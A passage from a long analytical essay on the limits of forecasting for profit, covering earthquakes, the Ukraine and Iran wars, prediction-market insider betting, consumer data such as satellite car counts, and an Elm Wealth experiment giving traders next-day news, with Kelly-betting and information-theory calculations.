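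Earthquakes cluster, which is the most useful fact for forecasting them over days and weeks. In the standard statistical model, ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence), every earthquake raises the chance of others nearby by an amount that fades with time. The chance of a big earthquake can rise a lot in relative terms and still be low. After a strong tremor near the Nankai Trough in August 2024, Japan's Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory for the region. The chance of a great earthquake within a week had risen from roughly one in a thousand to one in a few hundred, and none occurred that week.

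Machine learning has so far improved earthquake detection much more than forecasting. Neural networks find many small tremors that human analysts missed in old recordings. But when Samuel Stockman and colleagues compared several neural forecasting models with ETAS on Californian data in 2024, none beat it.

In the laboratory, however, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory trained a program to estimate the time until a small artificial fault next slipped, using the sounds the fault made. Their sensors sat beside the fault, which slipped often enough to give the program many examples. A real fault may produce one great earthquake in a century or more. This suggests that natural earthquakes are hard to predict at least partly because measurements and examples are scarce, and faster thinking does not supply them.

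The physics of earthquakes may also limit prediction. If a great earthquake and a harmless tremor begin in the same way, even perfect instruments might give only a few seconds' notice. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet combined satellite positioning data from 90 large earthquakes and reported signs of slow slip in the two hours before them. Other researchers then found that the signal largely vanished once they corrected for noise shared between stations. Nobody yet knows whether large earthquakes produce a usable warning that better instruments could detect.

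### Growing errors and better instruments

Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, sets out a more general version of this difficulty, using the weather. Forecasters have few observations compared with the number of ways in which the atmosphere can vary, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so their initial errors grow. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches the largest tolerable size E after

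d × log₂(E / e) days

If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. The gain would be even smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. Computing the same forecast a million times faster would deliver it sooner but not extend it. The 2016 draft of Sotala's paper quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who concludes that extra computing power does not help once "uncertainty dominates".

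Sotala accepts that such limits exist but doubts that humans are anywhere near them. His draft cites a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away.

It is doubtful that this carries over well to earthquakes. According to the same draft, expertise develops where patterns are stable and feedback is quick and clear. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but someone forecasting great earthquakes on one fault might wait a lifetime. A mind running 10,000 times faster would experience that wait as 10,000 lifetimes.

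A better answer to the argument from scarce observations is that a capable mind could choose better observations. Seismologists already use ordinary telecommunications cables as long strings of sensors by measuring how the ground strains the glass fibre inside. A faster mind might think of the next such technique decades sooner. It would still have to persuade cable owners to cooperate, or send ships to place instruments on the seabed, and then wait for informative activity on the fault.

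### What an imperfect warning is worth

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler could gain from advance information. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds, so that an outcome x with probability p(x) pays 1/p(x) for each pound staked on it. The gambler receives a signal y, which changes the probability to p(x|y). For the fastest long-run growth, he should divide his money among the outcomes in proportion to these new probabilities. His wealth is then multiplied by p(x|y)/p(x), whichever outcome occurs. The average of the base-2 logarithm of that factor is

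I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x|y) / p(x)]

This is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome, measured in bits. A gambler who gets one bit of information per bet doubles his money each time, on average in this logarithmic sense. No betting strategy can beat this rate at fair odds in the long run.

Nor can cleverer analysis raise the limit. If Z is anything computed from the signal Y alone, then

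I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing a recording can reveal or discard some of what it contains, but it cannot add information about the earthquake that the recording lacked.

If a region has a 0.1% chance of a great earthquake in any week, its chance over thirty years is about 79%, close to the early-2025 figure for the Nankai Trough. An alarm that sounded in 1% of weeks, with a 5% chance of a great earthquake in each of those weeks, would be a spectacular scientific advance. An earthquake would be fifty times as likely in those weeks as in an average week, and the alarm would precede half of all great earthquakes (1% × 5% = 0.05% of weeks, out of 0.1%).

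A gambler who could bet at fair odds and followed Kelly's rule would see these results:

| Kind of week | How often it comes | Wealth is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm, earthquake | once in 38 years | 50 |
| Alarm, no earthquake | once in 2 years | 0.951 |
| No alarm, earthquake | once in 38 years | 0.505 |
| No alarm, no earthquake | nearly every week | 1.0005 |

The alarm provides about 0.0023 bits of information a week, or 0.12 bits a year. That is worth at most about 9% growth a year, since 2 to the power of 0.12 is about 1.09. Knowing the exact week of every earthquake would be worth about 51% a year, so the alarm provides only about a fifth of the available information even though it catches half of the earthquakes.

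The 9% is a real advantage but not a dependable income, because nearly all of it would come from a single week about every 38 years. About three in four decades would have no successful alarm. In a decade without any earthquake, the gambler would roughly break even, as small gains in quiet weeks offset the losses from false alarms.

A trader would probably earn less in actual markets. Few people would sell earthquake bets at fair odds, since sellers expect a profit for taking the risk. The trader would mostly have to bet through share prices, which may barely react for days, as happened after the Kobe earthquake.

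Fast thought still has a role, because prices reflect only what other traders have worked out. Suppose the recordings Y contain the alarm, and rivals have extracted a cruder measure Z from them, which the odds already reflect. The information left over for someone who analyses the recordings fully is

I(X;Y) − I(X;Z)

If rivals know only the base rate, Z adds no information and the whole 0.0023 bits is available. If they have also found the alarm, none is left, however fast the newcomer thinks. For earthquakes, the total may be close to zero anyway. For many other events, the recordings contain much more information, and rivals have left more of it unused.

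### What speed could have done at Kobe

A faster mind in Leeson's job could have managed the danger without forecasting the earthquake. Japan has frequent earthquakes, and the formula for a straddle gives the loss for any given fall in the index. If a disaster costing £68 million has a 0.1% chance each week and the options run for ten weeks, the fair charge for that risk is about £0.7 million. A seller could have added that to the premiums, but would also have needed to keep the position small enough to survive the loss. A competent human could do all this in an afternoon, so it doesn't take superhuman speed.

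Speed would have been more useful in London. The Chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told MPs that some information about Leeson's secret account had been available there, "but it was never analysed" (Hansard, 1995). Barings had also sent hundreds of millions of pounds to Singapore without checking the requests against any known trading position. A mind that could read every file in minutes could have examined these records, but this would have helped only if somebody had asked it to look and then believed the answer.

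The other opportunity came after the earthquake. The Nikkei fell about 8% between Tuesday, the day of the disaster, and the following Monday's close. A trader who had quickly combined maps of the shaking with records of buildings, factories and port traffic might have seen that the early damage estimates were too low, and sold Nikkei futures before the panic. Faster thinking could not have removed all of the delay in estimating the damage, because inspectors still had to reach the ruins and count. And a trader who held the position too long would have lost much of the profit when the index recovered in early February.

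After the 2011 earthquake, the Tokyo exchange was closed from Friday afternoon until Monday morning. For a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human, that weekend would have lasted about 75 years. It could have studied everything published on reactor cooling, and perhaps decided to sell on Monday, before Tuesday's much larger fall. But engineers at Fukushima had lost many of their instruments in the flooding, so the mind would have spent much of that time waiting for the next reading.

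## The invasion of Ukraine and later wars: a foreseeable shock with an uncertain price effect

A large invasion, unlike an earthquake, takes months of preparation that outsiders can watch. In early December 2021, Ukrainian officials counted more than 90,000 Russian troops near their border, and a US intelligence report described plans for an attack with 175,000. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) gave forecasters these facts eleven weeks before the invasion of 24 February 2022.

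### Eleven weeks of warning

Metaculus is a website where volunteers estimate the chances of future events without staking money. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that the site's users put the chance of an invasion at 35% on 12 December, 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February and 89% on 22 February. The final estimate from the 174 forecasters in RAND's project was also 89%.

Many specialists did not expect a large war. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what they wrote in the winter of 2021–22, finds that most of them reasoned that an invasion would be ruinous for Russia, so its government would not order one. They gave too little weight to the government's growing appetite for risk and its poor understanding of Ukraine and the West. Extra thinking time might have helped an analyst who spent it rereading years of Russian speeches and decisions, but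 not one who never questioned the assumption that Russia would avoid a ruinous war.

The date was harder to forecast than the war. The White House warned on 11 February that an attack could come any day, and news reports named 16 February, but no attack came that day. On 18 February, *Ukraine Conflict Update 1* (2022), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, predicted an attack before the 21st. On the 21st, the institute's *Ukraine Conflict Update 4* (2022) said Russia would probably proceed in phases rather than start with a full-scale invasion. Three days later, Russian columns were heading for Kyiv. Metaculus users had also underestimated the scale, giving Russian troops only an 8% chance on 11 February of entering Kyiv that year.

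People betting real money did no better. On the eve of the invasion, the price on Insight Prediction, a small event market, still implied a 78% chance that it would happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the founder's explanation that one large trader had bought most, and possibly all, of the "No" contracts.

Suppose a trader trusted the 89% from Metaculus and could buy "Yes" at 78 cents. For a contract that costs q and pays 1 with probability p, Kelly's rule says to stake this share of one's money:

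(p − q) / (1 − q) = (0.89 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.5

The trader would have gained 14% if war came and lost half his money if it didn't. That was a good bet, but less than $400,000 had been traded in that market, so a large fund could have made almost no use of it.

### Being right about the war and wrong about the price

Share prices had been absorbing the danger for weeks. Let N be what a share is worth if peace holds and W what it is worth if war comes. If traders put the chance of war at p, and ignore any extra reward for bearing risk, the price is

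pW + (1 − p)N

When war breaks out, the price changes by only

(1 − p)(W − N)

Before the Iraq war of 2003, Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz compared daily share prices with the price of an event contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power. The S&P 500 fell by about 1.5% for each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of war, which implies that W was about 15% below N. If the same gap had applied in 2022, with p at 89%, American shares would have fallen by less than 2% when war broke out. News about how bad the war would be changes W itself, and could easily have a larger effect.

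| Market | Just before the invasion | 24 February | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow shares (MOEX index) | 28% below October's peak | Down 33% | Trading stopped on 28 February for nearly four weeks |
| US shares (S&P 500) | 12% below January's record | Down 2.6%, then up 1.5% at the close | Up another 2.2% on Friday |
| US crude oil | About $92 a barrel | Above $100, then about $93 at the close | $91.59 on Friday, above $120 on 8 March |
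| Chicago wheat | About $8.85 a bushel | Up by the daily limit | Down by the limit on Friday, near $13 on 7 March |

A trader who sold the S&P 500 at its low that morning had lost about 4% by the close. The Associated Press' *Wall Street reels, then recovers after invasion of Ukraine* (2022) links the recovery to President Biden's decision to stop short of the harshest sanctions. Bloomberg News' *U.S. stocks rise as oil pares gain after Biden address* (2022) adds that falling oil prices eased fears about inflation. These explanations came after the fact and may be wrong. If they are even partly right, the direction of American shares depended on a speech Biden gave after the invasion had begun, and photographs of Russian tanks could not have revealed what he would say. In Germany, which was closer to the fighting and relied on Russian gas, the main share index fell 4%.

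Oil buyers had to hold through an early loss as well as forecast correctly. Anyone who bought at $100 on Thursday was down more than 8% by Friday, but up more than 20% less than two weeks later if they still held it.

Betting against Russian shares was the obvious trade, and it made a profit on paper. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and must later buy them back to return them, which nobody could do while the exchange was shut. The exchange reopened in late March with short selling banned and most foreigners unable to sell.

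Larger samples also show that wars have no standard effect on prices. Massimo Guidolin and Eliana La Ferrara found that national share indices were more likely to rise than fall at the start of 101 conflicts between 1974 and 2004. Whelsy Boungou and Alhonita Yatié found overall losses in shares across 94 countries after the invasion of Ukraine, with larger losses in countries bordering Russia or Ukraine. A study by Amelie Brune and colleagues may explain why prices rise in some cases and fall in others. In major conflicts since the Second World War, American share prices fell as war became more likely and rose when it began, but fell at the outbreak if the war came as a surprise.

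That pattern fits the S&P 500 in February 2022 quite well. But it is less reliable than it looks, because there have been few major wars and someone has to decide afterwards which of them were surprises.

### Iran in 2026: a known war of unknown length

On Saturday 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Traders had partly anticipated the attack. Brent crude, the main international oil price, had risen from $60.75 a barrel at the start of the year to $72.48 the day before, according to Rubio's *How the US-Iran war took oil prices on a wild ride*.

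Exchanges were closed when the bombs fell, but by Sunday dealers were already trading oil privately at about $80 (Ma, 2026, *Oil prices soar 10% as tanker traffic halts*). Brent opened 11% higher that evening, and *Tracking Oil Prices Since the Beginning of the War 100 Days Ago* (Politis, 2026) gives a price of $77.24 for Monday. A trader who only reacted to the news therefore got a price that already included it, whether the order took a microsecond or an hour to place.

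Most of the rise came later. By 20 March Brent had reached $112.19, about 45% above Monday's price, because Iran had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20 million barrels a day before the war. The International Energy Agency called the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *War with Iran sent Brent crude back above US$100* (2026).

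Some analysts saw this coming, including Bob McNally of Rapidan Energy, who warned early in the war that markets were underestimating the danger and that oil could pass $100, according to Wealth Professional's *Iran's war with the West turns energy lifeline into markets' biggest what‑if*. He cited public information about the volume of oil going through the strait and Iran's stock of mines and short-range missiles. This is the best evidence in either war that careful interpretation of a known shock could be profitable. But it is only one successful forecast, and energy analysts had warned about Hormuz for decades before such a closure happened.

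Even the correct view was dangerous to trade on with borrowed money. Early in the Iran war, Brent fell 14.5% in one session after President Trump told CBS News that the war was "very complete", according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *War in Iran sends crude surging and funding cushions shrinking*. A trader holding oil worth seven times his capital would have lost all of that capital that day.

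The timing of the panic also proved hard to judge. In Fortune (2026) on 14 March, an analyst expected it to peak within one to three weeks. Yet on 4 May, seven weeks later, Brent settled above $114, higher than on 20 March. American shares had reached record highs in the weeks before, helped by strong earnings and enthusiasm about AI (Fortune, 2026). Someone who correctly foresaw a long blockade and therefore bet against American shares would have lost money. When US forces struck Iranian rocket launchers on 31 August, oil rose more than 3%, but the S&P 500 was down only 0.4% in early trading, according to ABC7 New York's *Oil prices rise and stocks fall after US hits Iranian sites* (2026).

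### Bets made just before the attack

A trader who buys a contract that pays out if the United States strikes Iran by a stated date only has to predict whether the strike will happen by then, not how oil or share prices will respond. Some traders have done this suspiciously well.

Polymarket, the event market at the centre of these cases, records every trade on a public ledger under account codes instead of names. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, describe six new accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on the strike of 28 February. One of them made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike by the end of that day.

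In an earlier case that has reached court, US prosecutors say that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit From Prediction Market* alleges that he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December, staked $33,034 in about 13 bets and made a profit of $409,881. If he held the contracts until they settled, he paid about 7 cents for each dollar he received.

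Polymarket says it spotted the trader and referred him to the department (Axios, 2026, *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid*). He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is provisionally set to start on 7 December 2026 (Charalambous, 2026, *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000*). His lawyers have asked for the case to be dismissed, and in October the judge was considering whether the bet counted as insider trading (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). Israel has also charged two people with using classified information to bet on operations in Iran (Michigan Public, 2026).

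Two studies suggest that these are not isolated cases. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Long shots, meaning bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less, won only 14% of the time overall but 52% of the time in markets about military action. Someone who bet the same amount on each of those military long shots would have made an average profit of at least 48%.

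The 52% is less reliable than a figure from that many independent markets would be, because bets on the same attack win or lose together. When American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, 19 long-shot bets won at once, and eight accounts shared $1.8 million. Some of the buyers may also have been copying others. Still, the bets were concentrated in the last hours before the strike, and there had been none on the winning side in the markets for the two preceding days.

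Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 markets and flagged 210,718 account-market pairs as suspicious. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million beyond what chance would explain. But profitability was one of the screen's five signals, so their high win rate is partly a result of how they were selected. Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that they cannot see what any trader knew or what other positions the trader held. Reports about single accounts are even weaker evidence. The Week's *Are insiders profiting from prediction markets over the Iran war?* describes a trader who won 93% of bets on Iran, but people noticed the account because it had won so often.

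If the suspicions are even partly right, a soldier who had been briefed knew more about the date of a war than anyone reasoning from public evidence. A faster mind with only that evidence would have been at the same disadvantage as an ordinary one.

The $143 million accumulated over two years is small by the standards of finance. Jane Street took in more than that on an average trading day in 2025. Bloomberg's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) found that small bettors dominated the biggest contract before the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so a large fund with perfect foresight would have run out of people to bet against.

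### How much earlier a faster mind could know

Anyone can read Polymarket's ledger, so insiders reveal what they know when they trade on it. In June 2025 the price of a bet on a strike jumped several hours before the bombs fell. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective says some automated traders already look for such patterns and copy the trades. Speed is profitable here, but the profit comes from someone else's inside information. The method would also become less reliable if people started placing fake insider bets to lure the copiers.

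A faster mind would have had far more evidence to use before the invasion of Ukraine. Satellite companies sold pictures of the camps, and Russians posted videos of tanks on railway wagons. A mind that compared this evidence with years of earlier exercises might have put the probability of invasion at 75%, the Metaculus figure for 19 February, some weeks sooner. If a contract paying $1 on an invasion had been priced at 52 cents on 18 January, in line with that day's Metaculus figure, it would have returned 92% in five weeks.

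That is probably close to the best case. Commercial satellites photograph a given place about once a day, so analysing each picture in a second instead of an afternoon saves only a few hours. The pictures also showed that Russia was able to invade, but not that Putin would give the order. If he had not yet made up his mind in January, nobody could have discovered his decision then. Before the strike of June 2025, there was hardly anything to photograph because the Americans sent decoy bombers and flew stealth aircraft from far away, with no visible build-up in the region.

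Faster analysis looks more useful once a war is under way. During the Iran war the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the Navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. Prices swung, the White House denied the claim, and the post disappeared within hours. A program built only to react would have sold oil at once and might have lost money when the denial came. A faster mind could have checked the positions that ships broadcast by radio for a tanker that had made the crossing. But ships in a war zone often switch off their transmitters, so it might have learned only that the claim was doubtful.

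## Consumer behaviour: sentiment surveys, car parks and card data

Forecasting the invasion of Ukraine meant predicting one man's decision, but a retailer's quarterly sales are the total of millions of purchases that customers have already made by the time it publishes the figure. A trader who wants the figure early therefore doesn't have to predict the future, and can instead count the traces those purchases left in car parks, card records and phones.

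### Which errors cancel out

Suppose a chain has a million customers, each with a 10% chance of visiting in a given week. Nobody can say whether a particular customer will come. But if N customers decide independently, each with probability p, the total has a standard deviation of

√(N p (1 − p)) = √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300

The chain can expect 100,000 visits, give or take about 0.3%, because unexpected visits and unexpected absences nearly cancel.

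They stop cancelling when customers change their minds together. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' decisions, the standard deviation becomes

√(N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ])

A correlation of 0.001 between customers would be too small to notice in any one pair, yet it raises the standard deviation from 300 to about 9,500, or nearly 10% of the expected visits. Having more customers hardly reduces that percentage. Recessions, fashions and pandemics create such correlation because they push many people in the same direction at once.

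Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers*, used the card records of about 2.3 million Americans to test sales forecasts for 966 companies. All their models did worse for companies whose customer numbers and spending were volatile. Their own model forecasts new customers, repeat orders and spending per order separately. Its error was 30% lower than that of the best established method of this type, but only 2.65% lower than that of a model trained on total sales alone, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. Knowing why sales were changing seems to have added little to the forecast of the total.

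The records end in February 2020, so the models were never tested on the pandemic. Nobody could have predicted the lockdowns from card records, but the records could have shown the fall in restaurant spending soon after it began. In an average week, a typical company in the data had about 4,364 active customers, which implies a chance error of roughly 1.5% in the count. A larger panel would reduce that error, but not the error that arises if panel members shop differently from everyone else.

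### Two seconds with the Michigan index

The University of Michigan telephones US households and turns their answers into an Index of Consumer Sentiment, which can move the whole stock market. In 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters bought the exclusive right to distribute the index. About a dozen high-speed trading firms each paid more than $6,000 a month to receive it at 9:54:58, two seconds before other subscribers.

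*Early peek advantage?* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) studied 54 of these releases between January 2009 and June 2013, using trades in S&P 500 futures. In the second that began at 9:54:58, traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts, compared with 87 in an ordinary second. The price fell by about 10 basis points in that second when the sentiment index was well below economists' forecasts, and rose by about 7 when it was well above them. More than 85% of the movement came in the first 200 milliseconds, about a human reaction time. The price had finished adjusting by the time everybody else received the number at 9:55:00.

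Only the fastest of the paying firms could profit. About a quarter of the trading in that second came after the first 200 milliseconds, when the price already reflected the news. If the fastest firms had made all their trades at the old price, together they would have earned roughly $190,000 on a typical bad-news release and $53,000 on a typical good-news one, or about $1.2 million a year. A dozen subscriptions cost about $860,000. The firms could also trade other securities on the news, so their total profit is unknown, but fees of this size fit Grossman and Stiglitz's idea that traders earn roughly enough from information to cover its cost.

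Thomson Reuters suspended the early release in July 2013 under pressure from the New York Attorney General. To see what changed, Hu and colleagues compared the Michigan index with the ISM non-manufacturing index, a survey of managers that all investors received at the same time both before and after the suspension. The table shows how many basis points a one-standard-deviation surprise moved the futures price.

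| Index and period | First second | Next four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, with early release | 8.26 | −0.44 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Michigan, after July 2013 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| ISM, January 2009 to June 2013 | 8.45 | 3.07 |
| ISM, after July 2013 | 1.34 | 1.19 |

The first-second price reaction shrank for both indices, so the end of early access to the Michigan index cannot be the whole explanation. Markets had also become calmer. But prices now kept moving after the first second following Michigan releases, as they always had following ISM releases. Hu and colleagues conclude that early access had made prices adjust faster, and that ordinary investors lost nothing if they didn't trade during the two-second window.

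That condition matters because an investor with an order already waiting at the exchange could still have lost money. In *Tiered Information Disclosure*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that traders in individual shares on Nasdaq who took up standing offers during the two seconds made substantial profits, and suggest that other traders may have borne the cost.

### Counting cars from orbit

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks to see how his shops were doing. In 2011 a company called RS Metrics began selling similar information from satellite images. Software counted the cars, and people checked the counts. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's data on 44 large American retailers from 2011 to 2017, with 4.7 million daily observations of 67,078 shops.

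For each retailer, the researchers calculated the share of parking spaces in use and compared it with the same quarter a year earlier. At 1,210 Target shops, for example, the share fell from 26.94% to 26.37% between the third quarters of 2015 and 2016, a relative decline of about 2%. The counts are crude because the satellites pass around midday, clouds block the view, and underground car parks are invisible.

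The counts nevertheless helped to predict sales. When growth in the use of a retailer's car parks was one standard deviation (about 5 percentage points) higher, its sales growth was 0.8 percentage points higher. The researchers had allowed for the previous quarter's sales growth, which was about five times as strong a predictor. A fall in parking was nearly three times as informative as a rise.

This modest improvement was enough to trade on profitably. Katona and colleagues tested buying the quarter of retailers whose parking had grown most and betting against the quarter whose parking had grown least. Over the three days around earnings announcements, the first group beat comparable shares by 1.66%, and the second fell behind by 3.10%. The difference was 4.73% after the cost of borrowing shares.

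That result is 3.9 standard errors above zero over seven years. If the announcements were independent, it would imply a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 3.9 / √7, or 1.5, and a loss in about one year in fourteen. Trading costs would lower the ratio, as would the price of the data, which was hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. An investor with $2 million on each side of the trade would have made about $380,000 a year, perhaps just enough to pay for the data. The data were therefore useful to hedge funds but far too expensive for someone with small savings.

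Individual investors appear to have been among the losers. In the days before bad results, short sellers increased their bets against the retailers with emptier car parks, while individuals bought more of those shares than they sold. Katona and colleagues caution that this does not prove a direct transfer of money from one group to the other. Their method of identifying individuals' trades is also unreliable, and missed 65% of them in one later experiment. Trading in the covered retailers also became more expensive for everybody, because the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 19% in the weeks before results.

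Professional fund managers lost out too. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, followed about 4,000 actively managed funds and found that they chose retailers' shares less well once satellite counts of cars in those retailers' car parks were on sale. The decline was about four times as large for funds based near a retailer's headquarters or main shops, because their local knowledge was worth less when rivals anywhere could buy the counts. After satellite coverage of a retailer began, the number of funds holding its shares fell by about 20% relative to similar shares without coverage.

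### Owning the measurement or understanding it

In both examples, most of the profit came from having a measurement that others lacked or would receive later. The analysis was simple. A program had to compare the Michigan index with the economists' forecast, and a spreadsheet could rank the few dozen retailers in the car park example. A faster mind without the subscription would have seen the Michigan number only after the price had moved.

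The case for the faster mind begins with the work of turning satellite images into usable data. Before a trader can use an image of a car park, someone has to count the cars, allow for the season and work out what the count implies for sales. At one minute each, a person would need about 39 working years to process the 4.7 million observations. A mind running 10,000 times faster would finish in under eight hours. It could then do the same for customer reviews, delivery records and till receipts, and check each source against the others. Katona and colleagues found that investors who combined the counts of two satellite companies could have built an even more profitable strategy.

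Traders can overlook data even when it is for sale, as phone app downloads show. Chen, Liu and Wu (2024), in *Do Investors Understand the Digital Economy?*, used app download counts for 831 American companies from 2012 to 2023 to compare each company's downloads with its average over the previous ten quarters. Buying the tenth of companies with the largest increases, and betting against the tenth with the smallest, returned 11% to 12% a year before trading costs.

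The profit came only from apps with no obvious source of income, such as subscriptions or advertising, and it disappeared among companies that mentioned their apps more often in official filings. Chen and colleagues think investors hadn't worked out how a free app, from a supermarket for example, would increase the company's earnings. If so, a mind with more time to think could have made money from data its rivals could also buy.

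Card spending also holds information that investors are slow to use. Agarwal, Qian and Zou, in *Disaggregated Sales and Stock Returns*, found that strong card spending at a company predicted returns about 1.5 percentage points higher in the 60 days after it reported its earnings, even after they allowed for surprises in the reported sales and earnings. The sales total was public by then, so the card records must have held some other useful information, perhaps a sign that demand would last.

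Documents take longer to absorb than single numbers. For a time, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accidentally gave a small group of investors company filings before the public received them. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts found in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* that these investors took minutes to bring the information into prices. Prices had absorbed the Michigan index in a fifth of a second. A faster reader could have traded on the filings during those minutes.

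Reading public material may not be enough, however. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, had four AI models search the web and estimate sixteen American economic indicators, including retail sales, every hour until the official release. Over six months, the best of them, GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists. For a trader, a tie is worth nothing. In the researchers' scoring formula, the expected movement in share prices is

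β (X − C) / σ

where X is the trader's estimate, C is the consensus, σ is the usual size of a surprise and β is the market's sensitivity to it. If X equals C, there is no reason to trade. Stronger models have appeared since, and may do better. But they would have to see something in the public record that economists had missed, whereas the owner of the satellite counts had facts that most economists lacked.

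A faster mind would therefore have a better chance of predicting consumer behaviour than earthquakes or the date of a war. The facts already exist, they are scattered across more records than any team of people could read, and companies report results every quarter. The mind would still have to buy the records or persuade their owners to share them, and speed would help little with either.

### What happens when everyone buys the data

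The profits from satellite data lasted longer than a simple theory of markets would suggest. For the first three years of coverage, Katona and colleagues found no clear change in how much of the news in companies' results was already reflected in prices before the announcement. After that, prices moved more before the announcement and less on the day, leaving less profit for the strategy. Traders who bought the data in the first year therefore probably got a better deal than those who bought it in the fifth.

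*The Early Bird Catches the Worm*, by Massa, Mensah and colleagues, found a similar pattern in ratings based on customers' comments. Funds that relied more on these ratings earned higher returns, but the advantage faded once the ratings became public. Profits from published trading rules also shrink. According to *Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025), McLean and Pontiff found that returns to 97 stock-picking patterns fell by about 58% after publication. That figure is only a rough guide here, because anyone can copy a published rule for free, and some of the original results were probably luck.

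Competition for data is increasing. The research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich surveyed 56 investment firms in the autumn of 2025, and 63% planned to spend more on unconventional data. David Easthope, an analyst at the firm, says that finding patterns in raw data used to require programming skills, but that a chatbot user can now do it in seconds. This reduces the advantage a faster mind would have in this work, which had seemed to suit it best.

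Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, examines this effect with a mathematical model and simulated markets. In the model, the gain from a stronger forecasting program is

I(payoff; M | p, s, F) / γ

Here M is the extra public history that the stronger program can process, p is the market price, s is the trader's private clue, F is the information a weaker program already uses and γ is the trader's aversion to risk. I is the mutual information from Kelly's betting formula. The gain from upgrading shrinks when rivals have already traded on the same conclusions and moved the price. In a simulation with neural networks, it fell by 44% as more traders upgraded, but the percentage in a real market could be very different.

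### Forecasts that change behaviour

Shimao's traders also create feedback, because the stronger programs' trades change the price history from which every program learns. Traders who never upgraded then retrain on the new prices and change their behaviour. In one calculation, the precision with which prices revealed traders' private discoveries fell by 16%, and nearly half of that fall came after retraining. A pattern learned from old prices may therefore fail partly because traders have used it.

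Companies also react to bad numbers. Kim and colleagues describe how Netflix, after reporting a loss of subscribers in April 2022, introduced a cheaper service with advertising and moved to charge people who shared passwords. Peloton, a maker of exercise equipment, cut its prices when growth slowed. An accurate count of this quarter's customers can therefore be a poor guide to next year's. Companies that know how funds use customer ratings also have a reason to pay for flattering reviews. Massa and colleagues found that funds bought more of a company's shares when rounding alone had raised its rating by one percentage point.

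Consumers may react to forecasts directly. A widely believed forecast of a shortage can empty the shelves, while a forecast of weak sales can lead shops to offer discounts that bring customers back. Evidence on how large these effects are is scarce, but feedback does not make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose sales would change by a% if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast of f% changes them by a further k × f. The forecast comes true if

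f = a + kf, so f = a / (1 − k)

Suppose sales are heading for a 10% fall, and shops respond to a forecast with discounts that recover half the announced fall. Then a is −10 and k is −0.5. Announcing a 10% fall would produce a fall of only 5%, while a forecast of a 6.7% fall would be correct. A faster mind could solve this equation instantly. To estimate k, though, it would have to watch what shops and customers did after earlier forecasts, and they might respond differently the next time.

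## The Crystal Ball experiment: trading with tomorrow's news

Traders have difficulty learning about an earthquake, a war or a retailer's sales figures early enough to profit. The investment firm Elm Wealth removed this difficulty in an experiment that gave people the news a day before the market had it and measured how much money they made.

The idea came from the writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who had conjectured that an investor given the news 24 hours early "would go bust in less than a year".

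### Fifteen front pages

Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn't Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a game that 118 young adults trained in finance played under supervision in November 2023. Each received $50. For example, a player might see the front page of a Wednesday's Wall Street Journal, which reported Tuesday's events, with market prices blacked out. The player could then bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year US government bonds at Monday's closing prices, and the bets closed at Tuesday's closing prices. Players could bet up to 50 times their money on each market and kept whatever they had at the end, up to $100.

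The 15 front pages covered one day from each year from 2008 to 2022. A third of the days had a US employment report, a third had an announcement from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), and Elm Wealth picked the rest at random. All 15 days came from the more volatile half of trading days, so the news had a good chance of mattering.

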